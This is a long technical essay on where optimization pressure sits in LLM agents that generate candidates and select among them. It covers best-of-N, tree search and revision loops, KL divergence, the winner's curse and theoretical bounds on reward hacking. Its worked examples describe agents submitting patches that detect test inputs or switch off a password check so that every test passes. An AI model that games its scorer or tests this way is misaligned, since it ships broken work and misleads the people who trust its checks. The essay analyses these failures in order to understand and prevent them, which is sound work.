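# Where optimization pressure sits in LLM agents that propose candidates and then select among them

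## How an agent proposes candidates and selects among them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or calling tools, to carry out a task. Many such agents generate several candidate answers, actions or plans, rate them, and go ahead with the one rated highest. Engineers build agents this way because the same model, without further training, usually solves more problems when it gets several tries and a reliable method picks among them. The danger is that the agent may choose a candidate that did not deserve its high rating.

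A coding agent might receive a bug report, write sixteen patches, rate each one and submit the highest-rated. Such an agent has three parts. The proposer is the model that writes the patches. The scorer rates them, and can be the repository's own tests, an LLM asked to grade code (an LLM judge), or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. The selection rule turns the ratings into a choice, here by taking the highest. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides agents into the same three parts, which it calls the generator, discriminator and planning method.

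*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 independent attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A scorer gives every patch a number between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring patch is submitted. Anthropic used a variant of this method to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on the same benchmark. It ran several attempts in parallel and used a two-part scorer to select among them. The repository's visible regression tests ruled out any patch that broke them, and an internal scoring model then picked the best of the rest. The success rate was 82.0%, compared with an average of 77.2% without the extra attempts.

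The scorer and the selection rule can be changed independently, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes both. Judges that gave whole-number grades produced ties 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. To address the ties, the paper's scorer averages all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of keeping only the most likely grade. The new selection rule is a tournament in which each candidate is compared with a short list of front-runners. By the paper's formula, 20 candidates and 4 front-runners need 90 comparisons, while a full round-robin needs 190.

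### Four arrangements

Best-of-N reranking takes a task and a number N, draws N complete outputs independently from the proposer, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). The proposer always writes the winning output unaided, so selection changes only how often such outputs appear. A candidate can also be an agent's entire run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, report that best-of-N over independent agents saturates quickly. They kept the rule of taking the best but applied it to teams of agents. With a budget of 100 agents, parallel teams of ten beat parallel single agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

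Beam search and tree search build a solution in stages and select among candidates at each stage. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial solutions, scores the extensions and keeps only the best. Tree search also keeps the other branches so it can return to them. In Chen and colleagues' version, the program picks the highest-scoring partial plan, uses the proposer to generate possible next steps and complete each plan as a trial run, scores the completed plans, and assigns every step the best score among its completions. For a coding agent, the unit may be a single action. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a scorer that ranks candidate actions before the agent executes one. Scoring is harder here than in reranking because a half-written patch provides less information.

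An evolutionary loop starts with a population of one or more candidates and returns the best one it has found after many rounds. In each round, the proposer receives some of the high-scoring earlier candidates in its prompt and writes variations on them. The scorer rates the variations, and the better ones join the population. Our coding agent would show the model its best patches so far and ask for improvements. The model's weights stay fixed, but its prompt changes, so what it is likely to write in each round depends on the ratings from earlier rounds.

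In a generate-critique-revise loop, the scorer gives feedback on a draft, often as written comments, and the proposer uses it to revise the draft. Chen and colleagues sampled several candidates per round and kept the best-scoring one for revision. They allowed up to ten rounds, stopping early once the score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row. Much of this selection rule concerns when to stop. When the same LLM is both proposer and scorer, researchers call the method self-correction.

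These families overlap. For example, the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tree searches in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a rewrite, which could also be classed as critique and revision. A more useful distinction is how the ratings affect the proposer. In best-of-N, the proposer never receives them. In tree search, they determine which unfinished text the proposer continues, and in the two kinds of loop, they change its prompt.

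### Proxy score, true score and reward hacking

The proxy score is the rating the system computes, and the true score is the quality its designers care about. For the coding agent, the proxy might be the share of visible tests a patch passes, while the true score is whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else. Benchmarks approximate the true score with hidden tests that the agent cannot run. They are a better measure than the visible tests, but a patch can pass all of them and still be one that no maintainer would accept.

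If none of the sixteen patches works, even the best possible scorer can only choose among failures. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate, called the pool success rate, is therefore the highest success rate that selection can achieve. This limit is often high. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench leaderboard, a perfect selector would have solved 98.9% of the tasks. How close an agent gets to the limit depends heavily on its scorer.

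In reward hacking, the proxy score rises while the true score stalls or falls, because the process exploits errors in the scorer. Suppose that one patch in a thousand detects the test's input and returns the expected answer without fixing anything, and that the scorer rates such patches above all others. An agent that draws 4 patches will submit one of these about 0.4% of the time, while an agent that draws 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time. The proposer and scorer are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of patches drawn.

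Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking more precisely. They consider a selection method with an adjustable parameter, such as N, where raising the parameter increases both the expected proxy score and the distance from the proposer's original outputs. Reward hacking occurs if there is a setting, the hacking threshold, beyond which the expected true score is lower than at the threshold even though the other two quantities keep rising. This definition is narrower than the usage above because it requires the true score to fall. A stall also matters, because if the proxy score rises while the true score stays flat, the gain in proxy score is all error. Both are trends across settings of the parameter, so a single disappointing patch is not enough to establish either.

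### How far selection moves the output

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made it than it was under the proposer alone; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over selected outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, writing n for the number of candidates, the standard formula is

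KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each candidate's score with its rank among everything the proposer might have written, a number u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The chance that all n draws land below u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the output's probability. The average of this factor's logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner, the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

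The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used samples of up to 60,000 in their reward model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 requires sixty times as much sampling but adds only about four nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In its counterexample, the proposer writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer rates 1 higher. More draws can only raise the probability of selecting a 1 from one half toward certainty, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

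The derivation wrongly assumed that no two draws tie, but ties are common in practice. If a coding agent scores patches with a pass-or-fail test suite and picks at random among those that pass, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the share of the proposer's patches that pass. When half of them pass, the limit is again 0.69 nats, however many patches the agent samples.

The formula is much more accurate for long outputs with distinct scores. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the proposer's most likely output. With sixteen candidates and a δ of one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. With a thousand candidates and the same δ, the bound is much weaker, allowing an error of about 2 nats.

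Even an exact KL value is not a sound basis for comparing different optimization methods. Gao and colleagues optimized against the same kind of reward model in two ways, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the proposer's weights to raise its score. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a given amount of improvement, and also for a given amount of reward hacking, because KL counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects the score. A coding model that adopts a new style of variable names has a large KL divergence but may pass no more tests than before, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially and add little KL. KL does give clean trends within a single method. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the proxy score.

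That is a reason to define optimization pressure as how strongly a process shifts outcomes toward high proxy scores, compared with one unselected draw from a reference proposer. The choice of reference also matters, because the KL formula measures distance from whatever proposer the agent uses. If training has already pushed that proposer toward outputs the scorer rates highly, a single draw still counts as zero nats, however much pressure the training applied.

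### Two meanings of "where the pressure sits"

Asking where the optimization pressure sits in an agent may mean asking where the search effort goes, which can be measured by counting samples, scorer calls and training steps. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws the main distinction between kinds of search effort. Training searches over a model's weights and makes a lasting change to them, while search at the time of use looks for a good answer to one problem and leaves the weights unchanged.

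Someone who asks where the optimization pressure sits might want to know where most of the effort went, or which part would have to be replaced to remove a harm. The answers can differ. If an agent draws a thousand patches and a faulty test suite ranks the worst of them highest, nearly all the effort went into drawing and comparing patches, but a better test suite would fix the problem. An agent that considers only three plans does very little selection, but those plans could still be harmful because of the months of training that shaped the model that wrote them.

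Replacement is the meaning that matters for safety. It can be tested by changing the proposer, the scorer or the selection rule, holding the other two fixed, and measuring how the harm changes. For the coding agent, one could use a more reliable scorer on the same sixteen patches and still take the highest-rated one, keep the patches and their ratings but choose at random from the top four, or keep the scorer and the rule but have a different model write the patches. The shares of harm removed by these changes need not add up to 100%. A flaw in the scorer does damage only if the proposer writes a patch that triggers it and the rule then picks that patch, so two different replacements may each remove all the harm. They often differ in how much benefit is lost. For example, choosing at random from all sixteen patches removes both the harm and the benefit of reranking.

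Researchers have run versions of this test, mostly to measure benefit rather than harm. *SWE-World* (2026) reports results for one coding agent with three different scorers. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 55.0% with a single attempt. Choosing the best of eight attempts raised this to 68.2% with one scorer and to 59.4% and 59.6% with the other two. The agent and the selection rule stayed the same, so the gap of roughly nine points comes from the scorer. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a finer range of scorers, from one that accepts every program, through artificial ones built to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of the incorrect programs, to the complete set of tests.

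When swapping one part of an agent doesn't improve results, the other parts are worth examining. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, had a very small model write 20 decision rules per session for two problems, factory scheduling and offloading computing tasks from vehicles. They then filtered the same 20 rules with a loose, a standard and a strict verifier. Stricter filtering did not increase the model's advantage over randomly generated rules, and on the vehicle problem the advantage shrank from 0.102 to 0.062 on the study's quality scale. One reason is that the loose and standard verifiers promoted the same rule in all 100 scheduling sessions and in 99 of 100 vehicle sessions. Adding the random rules to the pool did improve scheduling results, though this finding came from an unplanned analysis. The vehicle verifiers also barely differed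 in strength, so the vehicle results are weak evidence about scorers in general.

The same experiment shows why it is difficult to hold the proposer fixed. The model wrote its 20 rules while receiving feedback from the standard verifier, and the other two verifiers were used only afterwards. The comparison therefore measures how the scorer filters candidates, but not how it affects what the model writes next. In best-of-N, the scorer doesn't affect what the model writes, so stored candidates are enough. In a loop, testing a new scorer requires rerunning the whole process. The candidates will then differ from the second round on, so "the same proposer" can only mean the same weights and instructions.

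## What choosing the top score does to a scorer's errors

Suppose that candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the scorer rates each candidate at its true value plus independent noise with the same distribution. A single candidate's score and true value both average 0. With N = 100, best-of-N returns a candidate with an average score of about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true value and the rest is noise.

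Noise accounts for half of the gain because the true values and the errors have the same variance. In general, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors had variance 3 instead of 1, the top-scoring candidate of 100 would score about 5.0 but have a true value of only about 1.25.

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The scorer in the example has no bias, since its errors cancel over all candidates. They stop cancelling when the agent keeps only the top score, because an error that raises a candidate's score also makes that candidate more likely to be chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experimenters who adopt the best-looking of several treatments, derives the bias from Jensen's inequality.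 The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the estimates' averages.

The same paper separates this overestimate from regret, the value lost by not picking the truly best option. Regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its score. In the example with 100 candidates, the truly best one is worth about 2.5 on average, so choosing by the noisy score gives a regret of about 0.7. The overestimate is much larger, about 1.8, but it does harm only if someone relies on the score, for instance to decide whether a patch can go live without review.

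More draws still help here. With normal noise, a candidate that scores s is worth s/2 on average, however large s is, so raising the top score also raises the winner's expected true value. That value is about 1.1 at N = 10, 1.8 at N = 100 and 2.3 at N = 1,000. It grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of log N, but never falls. A scorer can therefore overrate nearly every winner without any reward hacking.

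### A rare candidate that fools the scorer

Now suppose there is also a rare candidate like the test-detecting patch described earlier. It turns up once in 1,000 draws and always gets the top score, but its true value is −10. For the coding agent, it might be a patch that makes every test pass by switching off the password check.

Such a candidate wins whenever the pool contains one. A pool of N candidates contains none with probability 0.999ᴺ, and in that case the winner is worth what it was worth before. The expected true value is therefore

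0.999ᴺ × (value of the top-scoring ordinary candidate) − 10 × (1 − 0.999ᴺ).

This is about 0 at N = 1, 1.0 at N = 10, 1.1 at N = 30, 0.65 at N = 100 and −5.5 at N = 1,000. It peaks near N = 26, and beyond about N = 175 the agent does worse than if it submitted its first attempt, even though the average score rises throughout.

The curve turns because the risk grows faster than the benefit. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about 0.7 to the value of the best-scoring ordinary candidate, but it raises the chance of drawing the rare candidate from 1.0% to 9.5%.

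### Changing one part at a time

The example is simple enough to run the replacement test exactly. We could replace the proposer with one that writes the rare candidate half as often, or replace the scorer with a corrected one that rates this candidate like any other, as its true value plus ordinary noise. The table gives the expected true value in each case.

| N | Original agent | Rare candidate half as likely | Corrected scorer |
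|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 2.3 |

Changing the proposer moves the peak in performance from about 26 candidates to nearly 50, but the agent still does badly at 1,000. Correcting the scorer prevents the decline, because a candidate worth −10 almost never gets the top score by ordinary luck. Lowering N from 1,000 to 30, with the original proposer and scorer, also helps, raising the result from −5.5 to 1.1. That is less than the 2.3 possible with the corrected scorer, but lowering N doesn't require knowing what the scorer gets wrong.

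Fixing a scorer's rare, large error can help more than removing its ordinary noise, even when the noise accounts for most of the mean squared error. Suppose the scorer gives the rare candidate a 10, an error of 20 points. The mean squared error is then about 1.4, with 1.0 from ordinary noise and 0.4 from the rare candidate. Eliminating all the ordinary noise would cut the mean squared error by about 70%, but at N = 1,000 it would only raise the expected true value from −5.5 to −5.1. Correcting the rare candidate's score instead would raise the expected true value to 2.3.

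*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for statistical models that recommend treatments. In its constructed example, the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and the analysts hold out part of the data. The model still predicts a large benefit from the treatment it recommends, when the actual benefit is zero. Optimization moves the choice to a region where data were sparse and the model's good average accuracy does not hold.

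Small trials will usually miss an error of this kind. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two scorers differ only in the quality of the candidates they rank in the top fraction δ, their best-of-N results differ by at most Nδ times the range of true values. A defect in the top thousandth barely affects the result with 10 candidates but dominates it with several thousand. Halving the fraction doubles the range of N over which the defect goes undetected. In the worked example, 97% of pools of 30 contain no rare candidate. A curve that rises up to the largest N tested may therefore still fall at larger N.

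### When noise alone turns the curve

Random errors can make a scorer go wrong in this way even if it has no particular blind spot. Gui and colleagues worked out how different kinds of noise affect selection when true values lie within a fixed range and the errors are independent of them. With normal noise, the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate rises toward the top of the range as N grows. With Laplace noise, which produces extreme errors more often, it rises to a plateau. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average for a candidate picked at random.

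A very high score can come from a good candidate or a large error. If the errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so a good candidate becomes the more plausible explanation as scores get more extreme. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and choosing the top score is little better than choosing at random.

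The best N can be quite small. For a task on which half the answers are right, the best N is 11 when the noise follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom, which gives thinner tails. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changes these numbers, because the shape of the tail determines where the peak falls. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal noise still brings the curve down eventually, and a smaller share only delays the fall.

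These results assume that the scorer is equally erratic on good and bad candidates. If it is most erratic on the bad ones, even normally distributed noise can push best-of-N below random choice, because the most extreme scores come from the candidates whose scores vary most. Gui and colleagues simulated six cases of this kind. In four of them, the winner's true value rose and then fell as N grew, and the largest fall took it below random choice. In one of the failing cases, the scorer still ranked candidates fairly well overall, with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

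Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for tasks with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, all normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

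n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are one point apart, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover n* is about 7. Reducing the 1.5 to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. The formula gives only the rough scale of the crossover, not the exact best N, but it shows how sensitive that scale is to the spread of wrong answers' scores, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

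### How often the curve can turn

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so its result depends on a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at score rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The winner's rank has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so the expected true value is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du.

At N = 64, about half of the weight in this average falls on the top 1% of ranks.

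Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about the shape of V(N). As N grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes:

- In monotonic improvement, every increase in N helps.
- In reward hacking, the true reward rises and then falls.
- In what they call reward grokking, it falls and then rises, as it might with a scorer that misorders mediocre patches but reliably recognizes excellent ones.
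- In immediate decline, selection does harm from the second draw onward.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers every bounded true reward. Suppose that the true value is 1 for candidates ranked between 0.3 and 0.9 and for those above 0.999, and 0 for all others. V(N) then turns twice: it rises from 0.60 at N = 1 to 0.72 at N = 2, falls to about 0.05 near N = 45, and climbs again to 0.95 at N = 3,000. Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition by proving that V(N) has no more turning points than Q(u). Raising N shifts weight toward higher ranks, which can remove a turning point but cannot add one. The theorem's claim of a single turning point therefore holds whenever Q(u) turns at most once. The original worked example meets this condition, since average true value rises with rank up to about 0.999 and then drops.

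Khalaf and colleagues infer the regime from the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at large N, but the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to small N because the lowest-ranked candidates rarely outscore even one other candidate. For right-or-wrong tasks, Yano and colleagues show that going from one draw to two raises accuracy if and only if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. A scorer can meet this condition by a wide margin and still rank a wrong answer at the top, and that combination produces reward hacking.

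If the curve rises to a peak and then only falls, an engineer who has some true scores can easily find the best N by increasing it until another draw stops helping. Gui and colleagues prove that no larger N does better in this case. The rule is less safe on a whole benchmark, because problems may each have a single peak but at different values of N, and their average can then turn several times. In the two-turn example, stopping at the first decline would give 0.72 when 0.95 was available.

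### A bound on the loss

Drawing Q(u) requires true scores for many candidates, especially the top-ranked ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the loss using two averages, one describing the proposer and one describing the scorer's errors on the proposer's outputs.

They compare best-of-N with some better policy for answering the same prompt. Regret here is the comparison policy's expected true reward minus that of best-of-N. The proposer's coverage enters through a coefficient C, the average over the comparison policy's outputs of how many times likelier that policy is to write them than the proposer is. If one in ten of a coding model's patches is correct, and the comparison policy writes only the correct ones in the same proportions, each correct patch is ten times likelier under the comparison policy and C = 10. A high C thus means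 poor coverage. The scorer's error ε² is its mean squared error over the proposer's outputs, and R_max is the largest possible reward. Once N exceeds C times a logarithmic factor, the bound is, up to a constant,

regret ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The coverage term, on the left, measures the risk that the proposer's pool contains nothing as good as what the comparison policy would write. The term shrinks as the pool grows.

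The error term, √(N·ε²), depends on both the scorer and the selection rule. Best-of-N makes any given output at most N times as likely as it was under the proposer, so the scorer's mean squared error on selected outputs is at most N times its mean squared error on the proposer's outputs, ε². The square root of this bound limits the average size of the error. The term grows with N unless the scorer has no error, in which case it is zero.

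Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any ε up to 1/4 and any N above a constant, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses at least √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Their construction places the scorer's errors on outputs so rare that they turn up only when N is large. In a simple version with N = 100, the scorer overrates 1% of outputs by 0.1 and is right about the rest, which gives ε = 0.01. If the overrated outputs score highest, best-of-N picks one of them 63% of the time. A scorer that is wrong by 0.01 on every output has the same ε, but with it best-of-N loses at most 0.02 relative to the best candidate in the pool, however many candidates the agent draws.

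The bound describes the case where a given amount of error falls where it does the most damage. The worst problem differs for each N, so the loss on any particular problem does not have to keep growing with N as the bound does.

Since one term falls with N and the other rises, some N balances them:

N ≈ (R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / ε)^(2/3),

and the regret is then of order (R_max · C · ε² · log(R_max/ε))^(1/3). With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the balance falls at N = 100, where each term is 0.1.

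We can also apply the replacement test to the formula. By this bound, a better proposer that makes the coverage coefficient eight times smaller lowers the best N from 100 to 25 and halves the loss. A better scorer whose typical error is eight times smaller raises the best N from 100 to 400 and cuts the loss to a quarter. In practice the two changes are hard to separate, because ε² is an average over what the proposer writes. A new proposer may write more good candidates but also more of the kind that the old scorer misjudges.

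Some of the loss comes from the rule of taking the top score. Huang and colleagues show that any method that samples from the proposer and scores the samples must, on some problem, lose at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). When C is constant, that limit shrinks in proportion to ε. Best-of-N does worse, since for every N there is a problem with constant C on which it loses about ε^(2/3), or roughly 0.05 instead of 0.01 when ε = 0.01. Their gentler selection rule reaches the general limit with the same proposer and scorer, so the difference comes from the rule.

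The difference nearly disappears under the stricter condition that no output is more than C∞ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the proposer. The coverage term then becomes R_max · exp(−N/C∞), which falls much faster as N grows. Right-or-wrong tasks fit this condition well. When one patch in ten is correct, the chance that N patches are all wrong is 0.9ᴺ, or about 1% at N = 44. The agent can stop before the error term has grown much, and well-tuned best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the general limit. For open-ended tasks, where the comparison policy might strongly favour outputs that the proposer rarely writes, C∞ can be very large even when C is modest.

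### Measuring by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They object to measuring success by expected true reward. For tasks such as dialogue or creative writing, nobody observes a numerical true reward. People or strong models judge which of two answers is better, and developers train reward models on those comparisons. Multiplying all the scores by ten also changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change which candidates best-of-N selects.

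They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a fresh draw from the proposer, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error, ε_pw, by how often the scorer disagrees with the true ordering of two random outputs. Their bound on best-of-N's shortfall in win rate again has an error term and a coverage term. The error term is N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw). The coverage term is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times what the proposer assigns, where M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

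They then prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring can beat the best trade-off between these two terms by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore close to optimal by this measure. It is also close to optimal in the number of samples it uses, since they show that some problems require about as many even with a perfect scorer. The guarantee for best-of-N extends to win rates against another model, but it weakens in proportion to the largest ratio between an output's probability under that model and its probability under the proposer.

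Choosing N well is still essential. The error term grows in proportion to N, and Sriraman and Block state that best-of-N still hacks the scorer when N is too large. In the original worked example, the winner beats an unselected draw about 85% of the time at N = 30, about 83% at N = 100 and a little over a third of the time at N = 1,000.

The two papers reach different conclusions because their measures weight rare, extreme outcomes differently. The lower bounds for expected reward rely on outputs that the proposer rarely writes but whose true reward is far from the scorer's prediction. Such outputs can dominate an average, but they have little effect on a win rate, where the worst possible result is a lost comparison. If the rare candidate in the worked example were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the expected true value at N = 30 would drop from 1.1 to about −28, while the win rate would stay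 at 85%.

The scorer's pairwise error has the same limitation. In the example, ordinary noise makes the scorer misorder about a quarter of random pairs, but only about 0.2% of pairs include the rare candidate. Auditing the scorer on random pairs would therefore reveal almost only the harmless errors.

For right-or-wrong tasks the disagreement matters little in practice, because win rate and expected reward differ only by a constant factor and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. For a chatbot whose bad answers are merely worse than its good ones, win rate is a reasonable measure, and Sriraman and Block's result is a good argument for keeping the simple rule. But if an agent can delete files or switch off a password check, some of its failures are far worse than others. Expected true value reflects how bad each failure is, unlike win rate, so Huang and colleagues' more pessimistic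 analysis is more relevant there.

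## The scorer: which errors reranking finds and exploits

The harm a scorer's errors do depends on which candidates they favour, and each kind of scorer typically makes a different error. A learned reward model can overrate outputs unlike those in its training data. A test suite passes wrong code when none of its tests trigger the bug. An LLM judge reads an account of the work and can give a wrong answer a high grade if the account is persuasive. An agent that runs its own checks avoids some of these errors, but it may check the wrong thing.

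### Learned reward models

In the classic 2022 measurements of reward hacking against learned reward models, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because plotting the true score against N takes a very large number of ratings. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Best-of-N selected answers by a smaller model's score (the proxy score), and the gold model's score served as the true score.

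As N grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over an unselected answer followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that differ from scorer to scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing samples of up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and its predictions held up.

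They interpret the two constants as reflecting different errors. Ordinary noise, the kind that causes the winner's curse, lowers α. They attribute most of β, and therefore most of the eventual decline, to errors on answers unlike the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

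One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. So single questions do not follow the smooth curve, and the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a large one, but does not measure any gap between the large one and what people want.

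With the same proposer and the same amount of training data, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the formula, halving β while α stays fixed doubles the largest possible gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, an optimum of about 20 candidates would rise to about 8,000.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

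Replacing the proposer changed much less. Gao and colleagues compared proposers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same small reward model. The larger proposer started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. By the replacement test, the harm in this experiment came mainly from the scorer. The evidence on proposers is thin because the experiment covered only two sizes and neither model had already been trained against a scorer. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

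Compared with best-of-N, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. A penalty on KL divergence during training, a common safeguard, acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

### How hard to select with limited preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one based on two limits to what selection can gain. They assume that true rewards across possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

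One limit concerns the selection. A process that moves the output by K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. The other limit concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Only a fraction p of all responses would make sense for a given prompt, so the data cover about 2pM usable ones. The best of m normally distributed rewards lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Combining the two limits gives

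gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a scorer that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and log M are both large. Up to constants, the achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of min(log M, K).

This suggests choosing a K of about log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger K selects on differences that the data cannot resolve. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the recommended number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to M, the amount of preference data. The rule cannot be used to set the starting number of draws, because p is an idealization that nobody has measured.

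In the theory, the gain levels off as K grows, so raising K too far only wastes effort. This is because the theory's scorer makes ideal use of its data and gives unfamiliar responses an average rating. A real reward model may rate some of them very highly, and then the true score can fall, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

The formula is discouraging about collecting more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

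Aouad and colleagues tested this dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a fixed 4-billion-parameter proposer, and scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had them rank up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score across ten amounts of data, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%.

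The exact shape is less certain than those figures suggest. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. With clean labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger scorers, by a statistically significant margin. Returns to data diminish steeply under all the fits. But the researchers used the gold scores to find the best N for each scorer, so their results show how much gain a given amount of data allows, not whether someone without gold scores could reach it by following the rule for K.

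### Tests that pass wrong code

A test suite typically passes or fails each candidate, and the agent submits one that passes. Suppose every correct patch passes, a wrong patch passes 5% of the time, and 20% of the proposer's patches are correct. Out of 100 patches, all 20 correct ones pass, and so do 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so a passing patch is correct 83% of the time (20 out of 24). If only 2% of the patches are correct, then 2 correct patches and about 5 wrong ones pass, and a passing patch is correct only 29% of the time.

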